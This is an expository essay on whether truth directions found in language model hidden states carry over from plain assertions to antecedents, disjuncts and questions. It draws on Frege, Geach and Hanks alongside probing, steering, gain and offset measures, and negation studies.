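# How language models encode the truth of propositions inside conditionals, disjunctions and questions

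## One content, asserted and unasserted, and how truth is read from a model's activations

As a language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In many models, these numbers differ in a regular way between true sentences, such as "Paris is in France", and false ones, such as "Paris is in Spain". Researchers have studied this difference almost entirely with plain statements. But people use much the same words to suppose that Paris is in France, mention it as one possibility, or ask whether it is. Testing whether the difference persists in those cases could help show whether it depends on the facts alone or on someone claiming that they are so.

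Take four sentences:

- Paris is in France.
- If Paris is in France, then the Louvre is in France.
- Paris is in France or Oslo is in Denmark.
- Is Paris in France?

A speaker claims that Paris is in France by uttering the first sentence, but not by uttering any of the others. Philosophers use *proposition*, or *content*, for what a sentence represents as being the case, and *force* for what a speaker does with the proposition (asserting, supposing, asking). The *frame* is the wording around a proposition that determines its force. In the second sentence, "Paris is in France" is the *antecedent*, the "if" part, and "the Louvre is in France" is the *consequent*. In the third, "Paris is in France" is one of two *disjuncts*. Antecedents and disjuncts are *embedded occurrences* of a proposition, meaning that it appears inside a larger sentence that does not assert it.

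### Why assertion is no part of the content

The German logician Gottlob Frege argued that a content stays the same whether or not anyone asserts it. He built this idea into the notation of his *Begriffsschrift* ("concept script", 1879), whose first chapter appears in English in *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1952). Every judgment there begins with the sign ⊢. The horizontal part, the content stroke, introduces something that could be judged true. The short vertical part, the judgment stroke, shows that the writer does judge it true. In Frege's example, a writer who includes the vertical stroke asserts that unlike magnetic poles attract. If the writer omits it, the sign only presents the idea, and the reader can still work out what would follow from it.

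A conditional gets one judgment stroke for the whole and none for its parts. On Frege's account, asserting "if p, then q" rules out only the case where p is true and q is false. (Ordinary "if" often suggests a causal link as well, which Frege deliberately left out of his symbol for the conditional.) A person can rule out that case while knowing nothing about p or q separately. Frege (1919), in the essay *Negation*, gave the example of a murder trial. Someone may accept that if the accused was in Rome when the victim died, then he is innocent, without knowing where he was or whether he is the killer. Frege counted one act of judgment here and three thoughts, namely the antecedent p, the consequent q and the whole conditional.

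The argument itself turns on the simplest of all inferences, *modus ponens*:

1. If Paris is in France, then the Louvre is in France.
2. Paris is in France.
3. So the Louvre is in France.

The first premise rules out the case where p is true and q is false, and the second rules out the two cases where p is false. In the only remaining case, q is true. This works only if p is the same in both premises. Yet the speaker asserts p in the second premise and not in the first. If asserting were part of what "Paris is in France" means, the words would mean different things in lines 1 and 2, and the argument would rest on an ambiguity, which it plainly doesn't. So the assertion must be something the speaker adds to p, and p itself is the same with or without it.

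Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, gave the name "the Frege point" to the observation that a proposition can occur "now asserted, now unasserted, and yet be recognizably the same proposition". He was writing against the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that an "if" clause contains no statement, only a specification for a possible one, much as a licence to export bicycles is not a bicycle. Ryle regarded "if p, then q" as a kind of licence to infer q from p. He argued that if this inference needed "if p, then q" as an extra premise, the enlarged argument should need a further premise of its own, and so on without end. Geach replied that the regress never starts, because "p, therefore q" is in general invalid and no licence can make it valid, while "If p, then q; p; therefore q" is valid with exactly the two premises it has. The reply seems right, and it allows p to occur both as a premise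 and as part of the conditional, which is all that the Frege point requires.

The better-known Frege–Geach problem applies this point against expressivism, the view in ethics that calling an act bad is condemning it rather than describing it.

Frege treated yes/no questions the same way in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918). Answering "yes" to "Is Paris in France?" says the same thing as asserting "Paris is in France", so the question must already contain the whole thought. The assertion also claims that the thought is true, while the question asks whether it is. (A question such as "Where is Paris?" is different because it expresses something incomplete, which the answer has to fill in.) Frege distinguished three acts: grasping a thought, judging it to be true, and asserting it to make that judgment known. Someone who forms a yes/no question has grasped the thought but may not have judged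 it to be true. *Wittgenstein and Frege on Negation and Denial* suggests that Frege could have added a sign to his notation, "?-", for asking whether something is so. Wittgenstein rejected the idea that content comes before judgment in this way, and some philosophers still do.

### An unasserted proposition is still true or false

A sentence can be true or false even when nobody asserts it. Geach used disjunction to show this. "Paris is in France or Oslo is in Denmark" is true if at least one of its disjuncts is true, so its truth value depends on theirs. But a speaker who asserts the disjunction asserts neither disjunct. If only asserted sentences had truth values, the disjuncts would have none, and the disjunction couldn't get its truth value from them.

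Geach also answered the objection that a disjunction's truth value depends on the truth values its disjuncts *would* have if somebody asserted them. He replied that this helps only if the disjuncts would keep the sense they already have. If that sense is enough to determine what truth values they would have, then refusing to say that they have them now is merely a refusal to use the words. He called this a "conventionalist sulk", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Antony Flew.

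In his essay on negation, Frege argues that it must be possible to ask a question whose right answer is "no", and that such a question contains a false thought. A false thought can also be part of a true conditional. For example, "Is Paris in Spain?" contains a false proposition, although the person asking has said nothing false. In experiments, a researcher can therefore label the antecedent of a conditional, or the content of a question, as true or false by the same standard as a plain statement.

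### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "Paris is in France." might become five tokens, including the full stop. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of the layer below. A token's vector at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes **h**ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ for the hidden state of token *i* at layer *j*. The model predicts the next token from the last layer.

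In most current language models, a token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so researchers usually read a sentence's truth from its last token. In "Paris is in France or Oslo is in Denmark", the hidden states over the first four words are the same as they would be if the sentence ended there, because the "or" comes later. In a conditional that starts with "if", that word can affect every hidden state in the antecedent, but the consequent cannot affect any of them.

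Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested which hidden states affect whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models label a statement true or false. Their prompt held two statements about cities with the correct labels, TRUE and FALSE, followed by the unlabelled statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved all the hidden states. They then swapped these into the Chicago prompt one at a time and measured how far each swap moved the model's output from FALSE towards TRUE. In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of hidden states had a large effect. The first was over the name of the city, the second over the statement's final word and the full stop after it, and the third at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its label. One would expect a summary of the whole statement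 to be in the second group.

Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the full stop, at layer 15 in that model. When they used the last word instead, the clearest pattern sometimes reflected which word it was, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

Reading truth at the full stop is more of a problem for unasserted propositions, because the full stop itself helps to mark a sentence as an assertion. Geach observed that ordinary language has no general sign of assertion. Even "It is true that" can stand in an "if" clause without claiming anything. (A few phrases are exceptions: "Does Jim know about the fact that Paris is in France?" does assert that Paris is in France.) The best clue Geach could find in writing was that a sentence in a work of non-fiction stands by itself between full stops. An antecedent typically ends in a comma and a question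 in a question mark, so a different reading there could come from the punctuation as easily as from the lack of assertion.

### Finding a truth direction

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property of the text. A *linear* probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and its weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. A *truth direction* is one along which the hidden states of true and false statements separate.

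The simplest way to find one is to collect hidden states for many labelled statements, average the true ones and the false ones separately, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean hidden state of the true statements and μ⁻ the mean of the false ones, so θ points from false to true. To score a new hidden state **x**, one multiplies each number in **x** by the matching number in θ and adds the results. This sum is called the *projection* of **x** onto θ (strictly, it is the projection times the length of θ). Usually one first subtracts the mean of all the hidden states in the data, so that the scores average zero.

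Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with a mean of (3, 2) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 1) and the midpoint is (2, 1.5). A new statement at (3, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1, −0.5), so it scores 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5, which is on the true side. A statement at (1, 2) scores −1.5, which is on the false side. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

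Researchers often measure how well a direction separates true items from false ones by its *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 1.5 and 0.2, and two false ones score 0.4 and −1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means that the direction separates the items well but gives the false ones higher scores.

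AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If putting "if" in front of every statement lowered all the scores by 10, the AUROC would not change, but a classifier with its threshold still at zero might classify every statement as false. Accuracy and AUROC can therefore differ greatly for the same frame.

A probe weights thousands of numbers, so it could find a separation between true and false statements that the model never learned. To check this, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, which erased everything it had learned. They trained four kinds of probe on 70% of a set of statements about animals and tested them on the rest. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. With the model's trained weights, all four probes reached 1.0, so the separation in this test came from the model's training.

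The direction may still track something other than truth. The two names are as closely associated in "Beijing is not in China" as in "Beijing is in China", but only the second statement is true. A probe trained only on affirmative statements might therefore have learned association instead of truth. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the matching negations. The probes scored above chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. So even among plain assertions, a truth direction may not generalize from one wording to another, and whether it does depends heavily on the model.

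### Testing whether a model uses the direction

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information about truth, but not that the rest of the model uses that information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, treats this as one of probing's main limitations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes three intermediate values, *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. Its output is the second value. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value recovers *i* + *j* perfectly, but changing that value from 5 to 500 would leave the output at 9, because the network doesn't use it to compute the output.

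Something similar could easily happen with an antecedent. To continue "If Paris is in Spain, then the Louvre is in…" a model needs the supposition, not the fact that it is false. The hidden states may still encode that it is false, as what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls "leftover" information from earlier processing.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and observe the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the hidden states and measures how much the model's performance on its main task suffers. Another method, *steering*, adds a direction to the hidden states while the model is running. If the model uses θ as a signal of truth, adding θ to the hidden states of a false statement should make the model treat it as true.

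Marks and Tegmark ran this test on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, with directions taken from other topics. They asked the model for a label, TRUE or FALSE, and recorded the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Call the average of this difference PD⁺ for true statements, PD⁻ for false ones, and PD⁻\* for false ones after the intervention. The *normalized indirect effect* is then

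(PD⁻\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

The effect is 0 if the intervention does nothing and 1 if it makes the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. If the averages were −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raised the average for false statements to 0.4, the effect would be 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75.

In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means from statements about cities had an effect of 0.77 when added to false statements and 0.90 when subtracted from true ones. A direction found by logistic regression, which fits weights to separate labelled examples, had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the gap in effect mostly closed, and logistic regression sometimes did better.

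Marks and Tegmark attribute the difference to other features that vary across statements, whose directions may overlap with that of truth. Logistic regression reduces the interference by tilting its direction away from such a feature, which helps it classify but moves it off the direction along which the model encodes truth. The results of *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fit this account. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for detecting the concept differed from the best one for steering, and steering favoured directions closer to the difference of means.

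The probe's weights alone also don't show which parts of a hidden state matter. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a True/False probe into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few recognisable components. When they removed groups of features from the model, they found that the features most aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones the model used. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites the opposite case, in which researchers could steer a model along a direction from which they could not decode the property.

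Successful steering is also weaker evidence of what a direction represents than it may seem. Marks and Tegmark built one direction from nonfactual text that was either likely or unlikely. Probes trained on that text were generally poor at telling true statements from false ones, and did worse than chance on some sets. Still, the difference-of-means direction from it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in LLaMA-2-13B. They suspected that the test statements explained this, because the truth of sentences about Spanish words correlates strongly with their probability (0.95). A direction for probable wording can therefore push a model towards TRUE on those sentences without representing truth.

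## One sentence in several frames: what a truth direction should show

Once researchers have found a truth direction from plain statements, they can use it to score the same propositions in sentences that don't assert them. Each of these sentences contains the proposition that Paris is in France:

- Assertion: Paris is in France.
- Antecedent: If Paris is in France, then the Louvre is in France.
- Consequent: If the Louvre is in France, then Paris is in France.
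- First disjunct: Paris is in France or Oslo is in Denmark.
- Second disjunct: Oslo is in Denmark or Paris is in France.
- Inverted question: Is Paris in France?
- Rising question: Paris is in France?

Changing the proposition to say that Paris is in Spain makes it false without changing the frame. The other half of each conditional is true because the Louvre is in France, and the other disjunct is false because Oslo is in Norway. The scores we should expect in each frame depend on what the direction tracks, and there are at least three candidates.

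### Three readings of a truth direction

On the *content reading*, a truth direction tracks whether a proposition is true according to the model's knowledge, whether or not the sentence asserts it. "Paris is in France" should then score high and "Paris is in Spain" low in all seven frames. Bao and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that a consistent representation of truth should depend only on a sentence's meaning, not its syntactic form. But they mean the whole sentence, and a disjunction doesn't mean the same as its first half.

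On the *whole-sentence reading*, the direction tracks the truth of the complete sentence, not of its parts. A question is neither true nor false, so its score shouldn't depend on where Paris is. A disjunction should score high if either half is true.

Conditionals are harder, because philosophers disagree about when they are true. On Frege's account, "If Paris is in Spain, then Oslo is in Norway" is true because Paris is not in Spain, which strikes many people as absurd. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) defends the account and argues that the absurdity comes from confusing truth within a theory, where the theory guarantees the link between the two halves, with truth in a model, which in logic is one particular way things might be. Anyone who labels whole conditionals as true or false for an experiment has to decide whether to accept Frege's account.

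On the *acceptance reading*, the direction tracks what the text, a speaker or the model takes as true. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), an early precedent, trained probes to recover what a text implies about the things it mentions, for example that a chest is empty and does not contain a key. The chest exists only in the text, so truth here can only mean truth according to the text.

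The acceptance reading depends on whose acceptance is meant, the writer's or the model's. Someone who writes "Paris is in Spain." puts it forward as true, yet truth directions give such statements low scores. The writer's acceptance therefore can't explain the results for plain statements, and the low score would have to come from the model rejecting the claim. But a model might still "accept" that Paris is in France while it processes a question about it. If that counts, the acceptance reading makes the same predictions as the content reading. The two differ only if a proposition's score depends on the text asserting it and the model then accepting or rejecting it.

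Supposing is a borderline case. On Frege's account, someone who says "If Paris is in Spain, …" only presents a thought. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker treats supposing as a temporary form of acceptance. He describes people in a conversation as sharing a set of possible situations that they treat as open. An accepted assertion removes the situations in which it is false. A supposition also removes them, but only while the speakers consider what follows. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) cites Stalnaker, among others, for the related idea that listeners compare how likely something is in general with how likely it is assuming the antecedent holds. If a truth direction tracked acceptance in Stalnaker's sense, true and false antecedents should both score high.

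### Gain and offset

A frame can change the scores in two ways. It can bring true and false items closer together, and it can move all of them up or down. Let A⁺ and A⁻ be the average scores of true and false assertions along the direction, and F⁺ and F⁻ the averages for the same propositions in another frame. Then

gain = (F⁺ − F⁻) / (A⁺ − A⁻)

offset = (F⁺ + F⁻)/2 − (A⁺ + A⁻)/2

The gain compares the two gaps, and the offset compares the two midpoints. A gain of 1 and an offset of 0 mean the frame makes no difference on average. A gain of 0 means the gap disappears, and a negative gain means false items score higher than true ones.

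Suppose that true assertions score +2 and false ones −2, while true antecedents score −0.5 and false ones −2.5. The gap falls from 4 to 2, so the gain is 0.5. The midpoint falls from 0 to −1.5, so the offset is −1.5. Every true antecedent still scores above every false one, so the AUROC is still 1. But a classifier with its threshold at 0 labels every antecedent false, so its accuracy is 50% when there are equal numbers of true and false antecedents. Moving the threshold to −1.5 raises the accuracy to 100%.

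Real scores also scatter around their averages. If each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC in this example would be about 0.998 for assertions and 0.92 for antecedents. If the scatter among antecedents were half as wide, their AUROC would also be 0.998, but the gain would still be 0.5. AUROC depends on the scatter and the gain doesn't, so a low gain by itself doesn't mean that a probe can no longer separate true from false.

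The offset is also easier to produce by accident. Suppose "if" adds the same vector **v** to the hidden state of every statement. Every score then shifts by the same amount, the projection of **v** onto the truth direction. The offset can be large, but the gain is exactly 1. This could happen just because the truth direction overlaps with a direction for conditionals. The gain changes only if the frame affects true and false items differently.

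Researchers can also remove offsets by accident if they subtract a separate average hidden state for each frame before scoring. Every midpoint then becomes 0, at least when each frame has equal numbers of true and false items. To measure an offset, they have to subtract the average hidden state for assertions from the hidden states in every frame.

### What later words cannot change

The order of the words limits what any of these measurements can show, because later tokens cannot affect earlier hidden states. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls this restriction "causal attention". More exactly, the hidden state of token *i* at layer *j* is some function of the states of tokens 1 to *i* at the layer below:

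**h**ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = fⱼ(**h**₁⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, …, **h**ᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its token and position, so two texts that share their first four tokens also share their first four vectors. Each layer computes its first four vectors only from the four it receives, so these vectors are the same in both texts at every layer.

The hidden states at "France" are identical at every layer in "Paris is in France.", "Paris is in France or Oslo is in Denmark." and "Paris is in France?" The gain there is therefore exactly 1 and the offset exactly 0, for a truth direction or a random one. A researcher who measured the first disjunct or the rising question at that word would find a perfect match with assertion, but the match would not be evidence for or against the content reading.

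This holds only if nothing else earlier in the input differs, such as an instruction to the model, and the tokenizer splits the shared words in the same way. It doesn't hold for models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of each token.

A marker can change the model's state at the end of a proposition only if it comes before that point. An "if" that introduces the proposition does, as do "either" and the inverted word order of "Is Paris in France?" A second disjunct or a consequent can also be affected by the whole first half of the sentence. But when the consequent comes first, as in "Paris is in France if the Louvre is in France", "if" comes too late to affect it. When only "or" or a final question mark signals the frame, the frame can affect the state only at that marker or after it.

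The state at "France" therefore can't yet encode that somebody is asserting the proposition. It can at most encode that an assertion is likely, given how such sentences usually continue.

### The predictions, token by token

The table gives the scores that each reading predicts at the first token after the proposition, where the frame has had a chance to take effect. Each pair gives the score for the true version, then the false one, on the invented scale where true assertions score +2 and false ones score −2. A score of 0 means undecided.

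| Frame | Token read | Content | Acceptance | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | full stop | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 |
| Antecedent | comma | +2 / −2 | 0 / 0, or +2 / +2 if supposing is accepting | 0 / +2 |
| Consequent | full stop | +2 / −2 | 0 / 0, or +2 / −2 within the supposition | +2 / −2 |
| First disjunct | "or" | +2 / −2 | 0 / 0 | +2 / 0 |
| Second disjunct | full stop | +2 / −2 | 0 / 0 | +2 / −2 |
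| Inverted question | question mark | +2 / −2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Rising question | question mark | +2 / −2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The odd entries in the last column come from sentences that are still incomplete. At "or", a true first disjunct has already made the disjunction true, while after a false one its truth depends on the second. The scores are therefore +2 and 0, which give a gain of 0.5 and an offset of +1. On Frege's account, a conditional with a false antecedent is true, so at the comma after the antecedent, false antecedents score above true ones and the gain is −0.5. Someone who rejects Frege's account would score true and false antecedents both at 0.

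Antecedents therefore separate the readings well. With these partners, consequents and second disjuncts don't separate the content and whole-sentence readings, because the truth of the whole sentence depends on the truth of that half. Changing the partner solves this. "Oslo is in Norway or Paris is in Spain." is true, but its second disjunct is false and nobody has asserted it. That disjunct should score −2 on the content reading, 0 on the acceptance reading and +2 on the whole-sentence reading. Similarly, the consequent of "If the Louvre is in Spain, then Paris is in Spain." should score −2 on the content reading, but +2 on both Frege's account of the whole and Stalnaker's temporary acceptance.

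The zeros are the weakest part of the table because they assume that the direction runs from rejected to accepted, with undecided propositions in the middle. It might instead run from "not accepted" to "accepted", and then a question would score −2 whether its content was true or false. The gain is 0 either way, so it is the safer test of the acceptance reading.

Averages can mislead here as well, because a gain of 0.5 for antecedents might mean that every gap has halved, or that half the items keep their full gap while the others lose it. These two cases would need different explanations, so the individual scores matter.

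### Tokens and controls

A single pair of sentences isn't enough to test any of this. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so a direction that separates them might only be separating the countries. Adding "Madrid is in Spain" and "Madrid is in France" balances the set, because each country then ends one true sentence and one false one.

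The frames also differ from the plain assertion in length and punctuation. "If Paris is in France," is one word longer and ends in a comma. A better comparison is "Because Paris is in France,", which has the same length, word order and punctuation as the conditional but commits the speaker to the proposition. For disjunctions, the comparison can be a sentence with "and". Schmitz and Mras, in their *Introduction* to a collection on force and content, point out that someone who says "It rained and the streets got wet" has intuitively asserted both halves. "Oslo is in Norway and Paris is in France." differs from the disjunction by only one word, so the researcher can read the model's activations at the full stop in both.

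Only the question mark distinguishes the question "Paris is in France?" from the statement, so no control can turn one into the other without changing the punctuation. Comparing the full stop with other marks, such as an exclamation mark, at least shows how far the scores move when only the punctuation changes. An indirect question such as "Anna wonders whether Paris is in France." avoids the problem because it keeps the word order of a statement and ends in a full stop. It can be compared with "Anna knows that Paris is in France.", although both sentences also make a claim about Anna.

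Consequents need careful wording because some conditionals assert them. In what linguists call a *biscuit conditional*, the consequent holds whether or not the antecedent does. For example, "If you are planning a trip, Paris is in France" tells the listener where Paris is. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests such sentences against standard conditionals. When the context makes the antecedent false, its expected answer is that the consequent is still true in a biscuit conditional but false in a standard one, because people often hear "if" as "only if". A set of consequents that mixed the two types would therefore mix asserted and unasserted propositions.

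In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give some evidence of how much the surrounding words matter. They trained separate truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the same statements in different prompts and compared the directions. One prompt put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. Replacing the final colon with a full stop barely changed the direction, especially in later layers. Removing "Answer:", so that the prompt ended with the statement's own full stop, gave a direction closely aligned with the one for the bare statement.

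They also tried two prefixes of the same length that didn't include a request for a judgment, "Green table running bright." and "Read the following sentence.", and kept "Answer:" at the end. In most layers, the resulting directions were unlike those for bare statements. Together, these results suggest that words between the statement and the token being read matter more than words before the statement. If so, a researcher should read each frame as close to the proposition as the marker allows. The similarity also varied by layer, so frames have to be compared at the same layer, and preferably at many.

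The best token to read from may also differ between frames. Marks and Tegmark noted that the largest LLaMA model they studied summarized statements at the end in a more context-dependent way than the smaller ones did, so a low gain at the comma after an antecedent could mean that the model stores the information at another token.

A probe's failure on a new kind of sentence could also mean that the model stores truth along another direction there. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that exactly two of two listed cities were in some country, and similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the two-city statements reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city ones, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern across definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. Probes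 often transferred poorly from one type to another, but a probe trained on all five did well.

If the assertion direction fails on antecedents, the next step is to train a probe on antecedents. Success would show that an antecedent's truth can be decoded from the model's activations, but not along the direction that works for assertions. Training one probe on all the frames tests whether any single direction works for all of them. The result would not show what the assertion direction was tracking.

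### Philosophers who put force back into content

The content reading assumes, as Frege did, that a direction can track content that is free of force. A growing number of philosophers deny that such content exists. Peter Hanks argues in *Varieties of Cancellation* that something can be true or false only if it takes a stand on how things are, and that to take a stand is to assert or judge, so the idea of a neutral content that is true or false is incoherent. In his view, the basic act is *predication*, such as applying "is in France" to Paris, and this act already commits the speaker to Paris being in France.

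This seems to conflict with the Frege point. In *On Cancellation*, Hanks answers that someone who says "Paris is in France or Oslo is in Denmark" does predicate "is in France" of Paris, but the disjunction cancels the act, so it doesn't count as an assertion. On his account, "if" does the same to the predication in an antecedent.

Critics have replied that cancellation undoes Hanks's theory. He needs force to explain how "Paris" and "is in France" form something true or false rather than a list, and they object that cancelling the force in a disjunction leaves unexplained what holds the two together. Hanks has since said that cancelling removes nothing. On his view, a cancelled predication is the same act in a different setting, one that contains more than a plain assertion does.

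He also argues that Frege's own view needs cancellation. Frege held that the form of a declarative sentence contains assertion. The antecedent of a conditional has that form, but nobody asserts it, so something about the conditional must cancel the form's usual effect.

A Fregean can grant this last point, since it shows that "if" overrides a convention about declarative sentences, not that assertion is part of what the sentence means. As for taking a stand, the philosopher Scott Soames, quoted in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), observes that people can imagine or visualize an object as red without committing themselves to its being red. They still represent it in a way that is right or wrong. The book applies this to a credit-scoring system, separating the question of what gives the system's output the content that a certain Lucie is high risk from the question of what makes the system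 take a stand on it. Soames's distinction is hard to avoid, given Geach's point that an unasserted disjunct can still be false.

The dispute is hard to settle by measurement. Schmitz and Mras call Frege's view a "plus account", because assertion adds force to a neutral content, and Hanks's a "minus account", because embedding seems to take force away. They ask whether the end result shouldn't be the same either way. For hidden states it is the same, because if an asserted proposition differs from an unasserted one by some vector **d**, one can say either that assertion adds **d** or that the other frame subtracts it.

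Hanks's view changes two of the predictions. He denies that one explanation covers all forms of cancellation, so his view gives no reason to expect antecedents and disjuncts to share an offset. A shared offset is more natural to expect on Frege's view, where both lack assertoric force. Hanks also holds that a question is a different kind of proposition, with conditions for being answered instead of conditions for being true. A truth direction could then keep its full gain in antecedents and lose it in questions. On Frege's view of yes/no questions, it should keep the gain in both.

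The philosopher François Recanati divides force into two parts to try to defend the idea that embedding cancels it. He borrows the terms *tropic* for the force that a clause's form indicates and *neustic* for the speaker's actual commitment. In "If it rains, the streets get wet" the consequent has the form of a statement, and in "If it rains, close the door!" it has the form of a command, but the speaker isn't unconditionally committed to either. On his account, embedding cancels only the neustic, and the tropic unifies the proposition.

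Of the seven frames, the rising question is especially interesting because it has the form of a statement but lacks the commitment. A direction that followed form would group it with the assertion and separate it from the inverted question, while a direction that followed commitment would group the two questions together. The comparison has to use the question mark, because the rising question is identical to the assertion up to "France".

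Irad Kimhi raises a more fundamental objection to separating force from content. According to Narboux's (2021) review of Kimhi's book *Thinking and Being*, Kimhi accepts Frege's observation that the same proposition can occur asserted and unasserted, but denies that force and content must therefore be separate. For Kimhi, "p" has no sense apart from its ability to occur in "not p" and other contexts. An unasserted occurrence displays the assertion without making it, much as someone can show what swimming is by moving their arms on dry land. This view counts against treating the plain assertion as a self-contained unit to which the other frames are merely added, and it makes negation part of any test of what "Paris is in France" represents, though it doesn't predict a definite gain or offset.

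### What experiments have measured

A frame can affect a truth direction only if the model represents which words are in which frame. Kim, Yu and Ettinger (2022) tested something close to this in *No, they did not*, using sentences such as "The nurse, who has interest in French cuisine, adopted a rescue dog." The main clause, about the dog, is the main point, and the clause between the commas, an *appositive*, is a side comment. They trained a small classifier on the last-layer hidden states of single tokens to predict whether each token belonged to the main point, the side comment or neither. It was right for 99.9% of tokens in BERT, 100% in RoBERTa and at least 99.2% in four other models.

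These are small models by current standards, and the task was easy. Every sentence followed one template, with the side comment in the same place and introduced by "who", so the classifier could have relied on position or grammar. The result also doesn't concern force in Frege's sense, because a speaker who adds a side comment normally vouches for it too. The same study found that the models made limited use of the distinction. People tend to object to a side comment with "Wait, no" rather than a flat "No", but all six models preferred "No" whichever clause the objection concerned.

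As of October 2026, no study seems to have measured a truth direction at the end of antecedents, single disjuncts and bare questions, and compared each with a matched assertion, so the table's predictions remain untested in that form.

The nearest experiment is by Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave Llama 2 and OLMo models a premise followed by a hypothesis, and measured how the premise changed the hypothesis's score along a truth direction. In one example, the premise is that a picture shows four children playing in water, and the hypothesis is that the children are wet. The input text calls the premise either "correct" or "incorrect".

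If the model relies on what the text states, calling the premise incorrect should cancel or reverse its effect on the hypothesis. If the model relies on its own estimate of the premise, the label should make no difference. This contrast is close to the one between acceptance and content. Schouten and colleagues built an error score for each pattern, and no probe can score zero on both. They found that the probes generally responded to context, but often to irrelevant context as well.

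However, their texts always call the premise correct or incorrect, and never merely suppose it or ask about it. The experiment also scores the hypothesis that follows, not the premise. It therefore measures how one claim affects the score of the next, while the seven frames test what happens to a proposition's own score when nobody claims it.

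## Disjunctions: the truth of the whole sentence and the truth of its parts

Researchers have tested truth probes on thousands of disjunctions, but they labeled the truth of the whole sentences, not of the disjuncts. Negation shows how a single word can change what a truth direction measures. Someone who says "Paris is not in Spain" does not assert the proposition inside that sentence, that Paris is in Spain, just as someone who asserts a disjunction does not assert its disjuncts.

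### Negation and a direction that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, investigated why directions found on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. They used six topics: the locations of cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, classes of animals, the home countries of inventors, and assorted scientific facts. Each topic had a set of affirmative statements and a set with "not" inserted. They read LLaMA3-8B-Instruct at the last token, at layer 12, and approximated each hidden state as

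**â** = **μ** + τ **t**_G + τ p **t**_P

Here **μ** is the average hidden state of the set, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors **t**_G and **t**_P are the ones that bring the approximations as close as possible to the real hidden states.

The general direction **t**_G points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction **t**_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. On topics left out of the training data, the AUROC along **t**_G was close to 1 for both kinds of statement. Along **t**_P it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

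This explains the failure. In the formula, true and false affirmative statements differ by 2(**t**_G + **t**_P), and negated ones by 2(**t**_G − **t**_P). A difference of means taken from affirmative statements therefore points along **t**_G + **t**_P, and the gain for negated statements along that direction is

gain = (|**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|²) / |**t**_G + **t**_P|²

where |**t**| is the length of a vector. If the two vectors are equally long, the gain is 0. If they are at right angles, with lengths of 3 for **t**_G and 2 for **t**_P, it is 5/13, or about 0.38. If **t**_P is the longer one, false negated statements score above true ones.

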